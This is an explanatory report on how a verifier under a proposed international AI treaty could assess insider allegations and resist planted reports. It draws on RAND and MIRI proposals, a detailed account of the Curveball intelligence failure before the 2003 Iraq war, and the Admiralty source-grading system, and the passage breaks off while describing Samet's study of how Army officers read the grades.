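# Judging Insider Allegations Under an AI Treaty and Resisting Planted Reports

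## Insider reports in proposed AI agreements and the ways they can be false

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would bind states to rules, such as a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model. Each state would want to know whether the others were following the rules. Arms-control specialists call checking this verification, and the verifier is the body that does it, or that body's staff. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the best-known verifier, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

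Researchers have proposed designs for an AI treaty that combine chip monitoring, inspections and intelligence work with reports from insiders. An informant is someone who reports a violation and claims inside knowledge, whether or not the claim is true. Most of the literature uses "whistleblower", which tends to imply that the person is right. An informant could be an engineer at an AI laboratory, a data-centre electrician, a chip supplier's accountant or a civil servant. A verifier that listens to such people will sometimes receive false reports, and a rival government may have supplied some of them.

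### Why the proposals rely on insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for insider reporting. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review. Drawing on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews, it identifies six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the intelligence work of states, which depend mainly on people.

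The argument for relying on insiders is that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies count contributors differently, and the lists probably omit others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. Who would notice depends on what the state is hiding. Researchers could spot a false declaration about a training run they worked on, while construction crews, chip and power suppliers, and finance or procurement staff would also know about a secret data centre. An informant need not know that a violation exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees check the parts of their employer's declarations that cover their own work, since they may know something that contradicts the declaration.

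A reporting channel is also attractive because it needs little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them, whereas regulators already run whistleblower programmes in other industries. However, a government could watch its employees closely enough to block their messages. Baker and colleagues propose that the government send relevant staff on routine visits to an office that the verifier secures, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. They still consider it unclear how effective such programmes would be, because a state could confine a violation to a small group of vetted and closely watched people.

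*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the idea into treaty language. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Article X describes individuals with evidence of dangerous AI activities as "a key source of information". Parties could not punish them or their families, non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and states would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues included these terms because they see a gap in the IAEA's rules, which do not explicitly protect informants from their own governments. A web version, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, has nearly the same terms for informants and differs mainly in the vote required for an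 inspection.

A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), covers the part of the draft that bans research. Insiders matter more there because chips and data centres leave physical traces, but a new training method may not. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The paper groups 28 ways of checking a research ban, ranks them roughly by priority within each group, and puts whistleblowers first in the group for covert projects. Scher's model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

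An international whistleblower programme might also deter states from cheating by making exposure more likely. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues and a 2025 work by Harack for this view. All of these arguments assume that humans do the work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect, and each researcher they replace is one fewer potential informant.

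### What governments have agreed so far

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. By late November 2026, governments were talking more, but public accounts of those talks describe no binding agreement to limit AI development.

The most relevant talks are between Washington and Beijing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After President Trump met President Xi in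 Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Wider efforts are at an earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants the framework by next year and with independent oversight. It describes the accord that American AI executives signed with Trump in September as mainly self-regulation.

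None of these accounts mentions a way for an individual to report a violation to an international body, and the US–China incident channel would connect governments. Scher and colleagues do point to one existing protection, the European Union's AI Act, which extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Any description of how an AI treaty verifier would treat informants is therefore a proposal or an inference from fields that already deal with informants.

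### Four kinds of report

Some reports will be true. For example, a technician might correctly tell the verifier that a hall declared as running existing models for customers is training a new model above the permitted limit.

Other false reports will be honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer reports a training job that she cannot find on the list of declared work, but the job is a repeat of a permitted run, which the verifier ordered to check the original declaration (Scher and colleagues list such reruns among their methods). Mistakes like this could be common. Beri and Baker point out that violations of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and that an employee may struggle to judge whether a system still in development counts as high-risk. Secrecy inside a laboratory makes mistakes more likely, since staff who see only their own part of a project may miss the innocent explanation for something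 that looks odd.

A fabricator invents an account for personal reasons such as money, asylum or revenge. A contractor dismissed by a chip distributor might invent a warehouse of undeclared chips, hoping for a reward and a residence permit. The proposals would offer both. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could encourage fake allegations, and suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm the allegation independently. That condition works better for money than for asylum, because a genuine informant may need asylum long before anyone has confirmed anything. Curveball, the Iraqi whose invented account of mobile weapons laboratories was used to support the case for the 2003 invasion, was an asylum seeker.

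A planted report is a false or doctored allegation that a state or another organised actor deliberately gives the verifier. An intelligence service might recruit an employee of a rival country's laboratory, give him altered computing logs and have him report a secret training run, either to embarrass the rival or to get inspectors into the building.

Real cases can mix these types. An informant with a true story may add invented detail for fear that nobody will listen otherwise. A planted report may also come through someone who sincerely believes it and could pass any test of honesty. In the draft treaties, both versions of Article X protect people who "in good faith" provide "credible information". Good faith covers the mistaken engineer, but also the person who sincerely passes on a planted story, and it excludes the fabricator only once he has been caught. Neither version sets a test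 for good faith or credibility.

### Acting on a false report and dismissing a true one

Acting on a false report exposes an innocent party to intrusion and accusation. It also uses up a short-notice inspection, and Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 of these a year on any one party's territory. Beri and Baker, drawing on the economic literature, add that if false reports succeed often enough, firms come to expect a penalty whether or not they comply, and so have less reason to comply. Dismissing a true report lets the violation continue and discourages later informants, who have less to gain from taking the risk.

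A verifier that raises its bar for acting on insider reports tends to act on fewer false ones but miss more true ones. In an invented example, 100 reports arrive, 10 of them are true, and staff score each one for how convincing it is. With a low bar, they might act on 9 of the true reports and 30 of the 90 false ones. With a higher bar, they might act on only 5 of each. As long as some false reports look as convincing as some true ones, the verifier can reduce both errors only by gathering evidence that separates the true reports from the false.

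How probable a report must be before the verifier acts on it depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *F* the harm from acting on a false report and *M* the harm from dismissing a true one. Acting has the lower expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed violation does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the verifier should act on any report with more than a 10% chance of being true. Scher and colleagues believe that the violations at issue could lead to human extinction. On that view, *M* is enormous and even reports with very little evidence behind them deserve action. But a hostile intelligence service can make the same calculation, and a low threshold makes it easier to plant a report that triggers action. Each false alarm may also do more harm than the last, because states that have been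 through several will cooperate less with the next.

Baker and colleagues make the choice easier by proposing steps between acting on a report and dismissing it. A verifier with inconclusive evidence could ask the accused party for clarification, then investigate the facility or staff in question more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the inquiry. For a mild step *F* is small, so the verifier can take it on weaker evidence. This seems right, but even a request for clarification may warn a violator that someone has talked and help it work out who.

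### What the study of 30 whistleblowers can tell a verifier

The probability *p* depends partly on the share of incoming reports that are true. Beri and Baker's study, the closest empirical work on reporting for AI rules, does not estimate that share. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group based in Washington. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the apparent motives. Where information was missing, they gave a range from the share of cases they could confirm to the share if every unknown case also counted.

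At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others such as a grudge (at least a third of cases) or money (27%). Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them. At least 40% had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on their report.

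Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and leans towards famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% sought anonymity. Most importantly, it includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reports are false. They also studied only what attracts reports, and deliberately left aside how an office should process them.

Beri and Baker's study is of some use to a verifier because it shows that people with grudges can make true reports, as at least ten of its successful whistleblowers did. The study cannot establish whether a grudge makes a report less likely to be true, because it has no comparison group of people who fabricated reports or were mistaken. Its finding that nearly all the whistleblowers understood the wrongdoing as a whole may also not apply to a secret AI project. If a state split the project into compartments, honest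 insiders would know only fragments, and a verifier that expected a complete story would reject their reports.

Figures from existing offices are a crude guide at best. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. This ratio does not measure falsehood, because a true tip can earn nothing if, for example, it is vague, repeats what the regulator already knows or describes nothing illegal. The number of tips is more useful as a measure of workload. By one estimate that Beri and Baker cite, 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or at least 500 each a year. An AI verifier would draw on a smaller pool of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Even if suppliers and data-centre staff are added to the pool, the verifier might receive few enough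 reports to examine each one properly.

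## Curveball: how an invented account came to be believed

Investigators may examine reports badly even when they have only a few. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies got nearly everything they believed about mobile biological weapons factories in Iraq from one man, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball. He had invented the story, and several officials suspected this before the war.

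The most detailed account is *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush appointed to find out why U.S. intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The commissioners and their staff saw classified files and interviewed hundreds of officials, but they did not interview Curveball or the Germans who handled him. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, published in the Los Angeles Times later that year, draws on interviews with five senior officials of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The BND had its own reasons to blame the Americans, so its version also needs some caution.

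### An asylum seeker with a weapons story

Al-Janabi, a chemical engineer in his late twenties, flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times, he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and would face prison in Iraq. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg he changed his story and claimed to have led a team that fitted out trucks to brew biological agents. He also named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them. The BND gave him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

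His account was specific. He claimed that the secret programme began in 1995 at the Chemical Engineering and Design Center in Baghdad, where he worked, and that in 1997 he helped to assemble a truck-mounted unit at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses about 10 miles southeast of the city. He said that trucks drove in and out at either end of a two-storey building there, and that an accident at the site in 1998 killed 12 technicians. He also helped the Germans to build a scale model of the site.

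Iraq's record made the account believable. UN weapons inspectors had suspected since 1992 that Iraq might be making germs in vehicles, and in 1994 they acted on a tip and stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad, but found only ice cream. The following year Iraq admitted that before the 1991 Gulf War it had produced about 30,000 litres of anthrax, botulinum toxin and other agents, far more than American agencies had estimated, though it denied ever having mobile plants. The WMD Commission found that after the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own reporting from Iraq on biological weapons. Al-Janabi was therefore answering a question that analysts had been asking for years, and they had almost nothing to check his answer against.

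### Reports from a man the Americans could not question

The BND refused to let American officers interview Curveball, telling them that he hated Americans and would not speak to them. When investigators visited his mother in Baghdad after the war, she showed them a bedroom covered in posters of American rock stars and said he had dreamed of going to the United States.

The Americans had no direct access to him, so they depended on a chain of summaries. BND officers questioned him mostly in Arabic through an interpreter, with some English and, as he learned it, German. They wrote summaries in German. US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) officers in Munich translated these into English and wrote their own summaries. Those went to the agency's human-intelligence branch, Defense HUMINT, and then to the CIA and others. The Commission counted almost 100 such reports between January 2000 and September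 2001. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry put the number at 112, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*.

People at different points in the chain came to hold different versions of the story. According to the Commission, al-Janabi claimed to have been present at the 1998 accident, while Secretary of State Colin Powell's chief of staff recalled hearing from CIA officials that the source had been injured in it. A BND supervisor told the Los Angeles Times that al-Janabi had only passed on third-hand rumours of an accident. Robin Butler, the head of a British inquiry, said that incomplete German reporting had led British analysts to assume that the trucks could make weapons-grade agent, when al-Janabi had described only a liquid slurry unsuitable for bombs. In December 2003 the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports told the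 Senate committee that al-Janabi had never claimed that his project produced biological agents. Defense HUMINT then withdrew that statement, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports.

Someone could have caught these discrepancies by comparing the English reports with records of the original interviews. The CIA asked for transcripts on 24 January 2003, less than two weeks before Powell was due to present the claims to the UN Security Council. Three days later its officers in Germany were still trying to get them.

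### No one took responsibility for validation

Validation means testing an informant's identity, access, motives and record, and Defense HUMINT did none of it. Its officials told the Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that if analysts found the information credible, that validated the source. The commissioners rejected this. Analysts can judge whether a story is coherent, technically plausible and consistent with the access the informant claims. The officers who collect the information have to establish whether he really had that access, what he wants, and whether a hostile service controls him. This is harder when they cannot meet him, but the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, routinely attempts it in such cases.

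The commissioners also found that the CIA's validation system could turn into box-ticking, and that both agencies rewarded officers more for the number of informants they recruited than for the quality of those informants.

Analysts judged al-Janabi's reports mainly by whether they were plausible. In early 2000, WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, compared the reports with earlier intelligence and found them credible, largely because they were detailed and technically sound. American contractors also reproduced the design he had described and found that it worked, which showed that such a plant was possible but not that Iraq had built one. As a chemical engineer who had worked at a state design centre, he could have talked convincingly about fermenters without ever having seen a weapons programme. According to someone present, WINPAC's lead analyst defended him at one meeting by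 saying that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and a colleague from the operations side replied that al-Janabi could have found them there too.

One American, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, met al-Janabi before the war. In May 2000 the Germans let the official attend a medical examination to learn whether al-Janabi had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that al-Janabi seemed badly hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told the Americans that he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 the British service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but was not convinced that he was wholly reliable, and that some of his behaviour was typical of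 fabricators.

WINPAC's analysts knew of these concerns and discounted them. The CIA did not share the operational messages with analysts in other agencies.

### Rising confidence without new evidence

Al-Janabi stopped providing new information in September 2001, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's declassified memo *CURVEBALL Background* (2005). The agencies' assessments grew more confident anyway. In December 2000 the agencies described "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. A year later the agencies sent Congress their joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, days before it voted to authorise force. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, after saying in earlier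 estimates that it could have them.

The Los Angeles Times links the change in tone to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. It reports that analysts had calculated the maximum output of seven mobile plants running nonstop for six months, though al-Janabi claimed to have seen only one. The confidence also extended to the estimate's judgments on chemical weapons, about which he had claimed no inside knowledge. The newspaper's *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes one analyst who told the Commission that much of the confidence in those judgments rested on the biological ones.

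Readers of the estimate could not have known how little evidence supported it. It called al-Janabi "credible", a word that apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. It did not mention that no American agency had direct access to him or that his handlers found him difficult. It also attributed the judgment about mobile plants to several sources, though al-Janabi had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and each of the others had supplied one.

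### Other defectors and satellite pictures as corroboration

Analysts at the time believed that three more people had confirmed the mobile plants. One was another asylum seeker, who gave a single report in June 2001 and took it back in October 2003. Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected that report. Another gave a single report of fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars, and the Commission discusses him further only in the classified version of its report.

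The remaining source had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. After his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service concluded that he was a fabricator, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, which warned other agencies not to trust him. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts who came across the report had to remember the warning and recognise that the report came from him, which was not always obvious. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not object, because he did not realise that it included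 this source's claim.

The talk of other sources also reassured the Germans. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that American colleagues kept assuring them that three or four sources backed Curveball. When one of the officials watched Powell speak, he assumed that the Americans must have had much more evidence from satellites and spies. The American analysts, meanwhile, were relying on Curveball, whom the BND had never been able to verify.

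The CIA also had satellite images of farm buildings where al-Janabi claimed the trucks were hidden. An analyst told the Senate committee that these counted as corroboration, even though nobody could find any sign of the plants. But the buildings would have been there whether or not he was lying. Margaret Henoch, a CIA operations manager, objected at the time that the supporting evidence showed he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of weapons work there.

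In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that images of Djerf al Nadaf contradicted Curveball's story, because they showed a wall across the route he claimed the trucks took. Analysts set this aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They treated other failures to find evidence in the same way. A CIA memo for a senior policymaker cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so concealment was a reasonable possibility. But if analysts explain every failed search as concealment, no failed search can count against the claim.

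### Who warned Tenet and McLaughlin

The sharpest dispute is over what CIA leaders knew before Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Prados (2007) describes the competing versions in *The Record on Curveball*, written for the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

In September or October 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington. Drumheller says the German described al-Janabi as crazy, probably a fabricator, and not worth meeting, and warned that the BND would deny this in public. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later wrote that the German, asked about the lunch several years afterwards, denied using the word "fabricator" and recalled warning only that this was a single source whom nobody could verify. Drumheller says he passed on what he had heard,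 but admits he did not think it very important because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

The disagreement inside the CIA came to a head at a meeting on 19 December. Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that no one had vetted the informant, and that his reporting had improved while he was seeking residence in Germany and declined once he had it. WINPAC's analyst countered that the reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The executive assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had called the meeting. The assistant considered the analyst the authority on the case and played down Henoch's doubts in his written summary. In a message that arrived the next day, the BND again refused access but allowed public use of the information if the Americans protected the source. According to Prados, the message included a letter from the BND's president to Tenet.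 Tenet says he never saw the letter and had simply heard that the Germans had cleared the material.

Drumheller told the Commission that he struck the Curveball passages from a draft of Powell's speech and warned McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, his calendar shows none, and he calls it inconceivable that he would have let the claims through after hearing that. Two colleagues, Henoch and the head of operations, James Pavitt, did recall Drumheller describing the conversation to them around that time. McLaughlin remembers asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February 2003 and receiving strong assurances. The night before the speech, Tenet telephoned Drumheller. Drumheller recalls that he told Tenet the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says he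 called only to get a phone number and denies that they discussed Curveball.

The commissioners were confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form. They were less sure that he heard them in full, and they found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell. Prados is harsher, and finds the two men's statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The records show that the objections became milder as officials put them in writing and sent them upwards. On 4 February the American who had met al-Janabi emailed a superior to question using him as the "backbone" of a major finding. The superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, but that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. There is no evidence that anyone sent it. The superior later told Senate investigators that he was only expressing his view that war was inevitable.

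### What inspectors and his former employer revealed

UN inspectors searched Djerf al Nadaf three days after the speech. According to the Los Angeles Times, they spent three and a half hours there. The warehouse was locked, so Rocco Casagrande, an American microbiologist, climbed in through a metal flap and over a heap of corn. He took samples from cracks in the floor, holes in the wall and a discarded shower basin, and tested them that afternoon for bacterial or viral DNA. All were negative. Negative samples five years after an alleged accident might not have been strong evidence on their own, but the building was harder to reconcile with Curveball's account, because it had no garage doors at the ends and a solid six-foot wall surrounded most of it.

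Inspectors went to the other sites he had named, questioned managers, seized documents and used ground-penetrating radar. On 7 March their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of mobile biological plants. The invasion began about two weeks later.

After the invasion the CIA briefly thought it had been right. Troops had found two trailers carrying equipment, and al-Janabi picked out parts in photographs that resembled those he had described. In a May 2003 paper, the CIA and DIA declared the trailers germ plants. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team sent to look for the weapons, later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

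That group also investigated al-Janabi himself. A CIA-led unit found his personnel file in an Iraqi government storeroom. He had been a trainee engineer, not a project manager, and had finished last in his class, not first. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. In September his former supervisors, friends and relatives confirmed the dismissal, and relatives added that he had spent long periods abroad between 1995 and 1999. Travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. By the end of October the investigating analysts had told the head of the Survey Group that al-Janabi's reporting was "all false".

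According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), people al-Janabi had named confirmed some of what he had said about staff and legitimate projects at the design centre, but none supported his claim of a mobile weapons programme. These people ranged from actively helpful to evasive, so their denials alone would have been weak evidence, but the file and the travel records did not depend on their honesty. Papers at the centre also showed that in 1995 officials had considered putting seed-handling equipment on trucks. Al-Janabi may have heard of that idea and built on it, though nobody has established this.

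### Withdrawal and admission

The CIA was slow to concede this. Some of its managers wanted the Survey Group to finish first, and WINPAC analysts said these managers also worried about how a retreat would look. Two analysts who pressed for a correction had to leave the weapons centre. The Germans let the CIA interview al-Janabi in March 2004, a year after the invasion. An officer fluent in German took him through the satellite pictures and the contradictions in his account. Al-Janabi sometimes suggested that a photograph was doctored and sometimes fell silent, but he could not explain the wall. In May 2004 the agencies withdrew his reporting, after taking more than a month to track down everything based on it.

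The Commission found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed Curveball. As far as investigators know, he invented his account himself and was not passing on a planted report. The CIA thought he wanted permanent asylum, which fits his loss of interest once he had it.

In 2011 he gave the Guardian a different reason, saying he had made up the story to bring down Saddam Hussein and was proud of it, RFE/RL reported. He repeated the admission to the BBC the following year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). The confession settles whether he lied, but it is weaker evidence of why, since toppling a dictator is a more flattering motive than getting a visa and he had years to think of it. He could also have had both motives.

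### Which lessons apply to an AI treaty

A treaty verifier could easily find itself in the DIA's position. A state's intelligence service might pass on an engineer's account of a secret training run, refuse to let anyone meet him, and then describe him as reliable. The verifier should treat such an account as a lead to investigate and ask for the original interview record before staff begin work on summaries. It should also name the person who must validate each informant, because each agency that handled Curveball could believe that another had validated him. Technical fluency would be a particularly poor guide to an informant's reliability in AI. Researchers publish so much about how to train models that a competent engineer could describe a plausible violation from the literature.

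The fate of the fabrication notice suggests that agencies should attach doubts about a report to the report itself and to every document that uses it. The DIA later began reissuing reports with the warning attached. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers relied on which source, so withdrawing a bad report could leave its conclusions in circulation.

The politics of judging allegations under an AI treaty would probably be different. Al-Janabi's claims suited officials who already believed them. Michael Rudin, who produced the BBC documentary, said as much in The World's *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public* (2013), and Powell's former chief of staff told the programme that intelligence was being fitted around policy. The Commission partly disagreed, finding no evidence of political pressure on analysts and blaming their assumptions and poor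 methods. An international verifier would answer to the accused state as well as the accuser, and its staff might lean towards disbelief, since confirming a serious violation could break the agreement. Wrongful disbelief also occurred in the Iraq case. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence officers treated their reports as disinformation because they contradicted the accepted view.

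The case is no reason to avoid inspecting on the word of one doubtful informant, because inspectors got the right answer in an afternoon. The serious mistake was going to war without taking their result into account. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* makes this point in its title. A similar visit to a data centre might be less conclusive, because a hall running a forbidden training job can look the same as one serving customers, and there may be no misplaced wall to contradict the informant's account.

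Employment records should be as useful in an AI case as they were in Baghdad, but asking for them is dangerous. CIA officers believed that Iraq would kill al-Janabi's family if it learned who he was, and a request for his file would have given him away. A verifier could avoid this by routinely collecting staff lists and employment dates for every declared site, before any report arrives.

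## Receiving a report and grading its source and content

The Americans who relied on Curveball's reports could not quickly check his own words. A verifier can avoid that problem in the first hours of a case, before anyone decides whether to believe the report. Its intake procedure would have to draw on lessons from such failures and on how intelligence services handle information.

### The first hours

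Whoever receives a report should save it exactly as it arrived, along with the time, channel and language, and do all further work on copies. For a written message, staff can also store a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. For a phone call, they need a recording or a word-for-word note. Anything that could identify the informant, such as a phone number, should go in a separate file that very few people can open.

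Staff then split the report into separate claims, because a single message can mix true and false ones, as Curveball's account did. If staff grade a report as a whole, the parts they can easily check will make the main allegation seem more credible.

Next to each claim, staff record whether the informant says they saw what it describes, took part in it, read about it, heard about it from someone else or worked it out. For hearsay, staff need to ask who told the informant and when, if it is safe to do so. They should also ask who else the informant has told, because the same story may later arrive from a journalist or a government and look like confirmation.

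The intake record should also cover urgency and danger to the informant. An operator may be about to move chips or delete logs, in which case a two-week review is too slow. Danger limits how the verifier can check the claim. If only four people know that a hall is locked at night, asking about that hall gives the employer four suspects. The record should therefore include a rough count of the people who could know each claim and a safe way to contact the informant.

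The person who deals with the informant (the handler) should not judge whether the claims are true. A handler who has spent weeks keeping a frightened engineer safe will probably want her to be right. An assessor who never meets her can judge most of the claims without learning her name. But the handler must still give the assessor written notes of any doubts and anything odd about the informant's behaviour, and the assessor should read them before grading the source. In the Curveball case, some analysts never received such doubts.

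All of this takes hours of skilled work per report, so the verifier could not keep up if someone used generative AI to flood it with false ones.

### Letters for the source, numbers for the information

NATO forces and many police services grade reports with the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The assessor gives the source a letter and the information a number, and should decide each independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested the following version on US Army officers.

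| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A C2 report, for example, is probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source. The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. In the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard, which Dragos posted for a university working group, an A source is a "tried and trusted source" and a B source has succeeded before but still leaves some doubt. An E source has proved unworthy of confidence.

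The number is the assessor's view of whether the claim is true, given everything else the verifier knows. Under the NATO standard, a claim gets a 1 if a different source has already reported the same thing, a 5 if it contradicts earlier information or an established pattern, and a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with.

The definition of a content grade of 1 is weaker than it looks. Samet asked what an assessor should do when a few sources confirm each other's highly improbable reports. An assessor who applied the label literally could have given Curveball's report of mobile plants a 1, because other defectors had described them too.

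A first-time anonymous informant is normally graded F for reliability because there is no record to judge. An E requires evidence of past failure. The US Army's field manual, quoted in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, defines an E source as one with a history of invalid information and says an F source "may or may not be reliable". Suppose one report in ten is true. A new claim from an F source then has a 10% chance of being true until other evidence changes that, and an E grade should lower the chance. By these definitions Curveball was an F at the outset, and his many reports should not have improved his grade, because nobody had confirmed the part about weapons.

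### Grading an invented report

Suppose an anonymous message arrives through the verifier's web form. The writer claims to be a night technician at a data centre that, according to its operator, only runs existing models for customers. The writer says the operator has closed Hall 4 to most staff since March. The writer has counted the racks and estimates that the hall holds 9,000 AI chips missing from the declared inventory. A friend on the research team told the writer that the chips are training a model above the permitted limit. Managers have told staff to describe the closure as cooling repairs, and the writer expects the operator to move the chips before an inspection in June.

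| Claim | Basis | What the verifier already holds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer works nights at the site | Own experience | A staff list, but no name to look up | F6 |
| Hall 4 has been closed since March | Saw it | The operator's notice of closure for cooling repairs | F1 |
| Managers told staff to mention cooling repairs | Heard a manager | The same notice, which fits an honest closure equally well | F3 |
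| The hall holds 9,000 undeclared chips | Counted racks | Declared electricity use, flat since January | F4 |
| The chips are training a model above the limit | Heard from a friend | Nothing directly for or against | F6 |
| The operator will move the chips before June | Own prediction | Nothing | None |

The F1 grade adds little, because anyone who had read the operator's notice, including another country's intelligence service, could have written that the hall was closed. The F4 grade is provisional. Thousands of extra chips would draw several megawatts, so flat electricity use is evidence against their presence, but the figures come from the operator, who would understate them if the allegation were true. The electricity supplier's records would be a better check, and the verifier could collect them routinely, as it would staff lists.

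The writer's prediction gets no grade because it is not yet true or false, but it makes the case more urgent. The training claim passed through two people, and the assessor knows nothing about the reliability of either. It also depends on the chips being there, so it can't be more probable than the F4 claim about the chips, which the grade "F6" alone doesn't show.

### How officers used the marks in tests

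Samet, a psychologist at the US Army's research institute, studied how officers interpreted the grades. He tested 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scales before. They completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 for incoherent answers, so his figures probably make the system look slightly better than it is.

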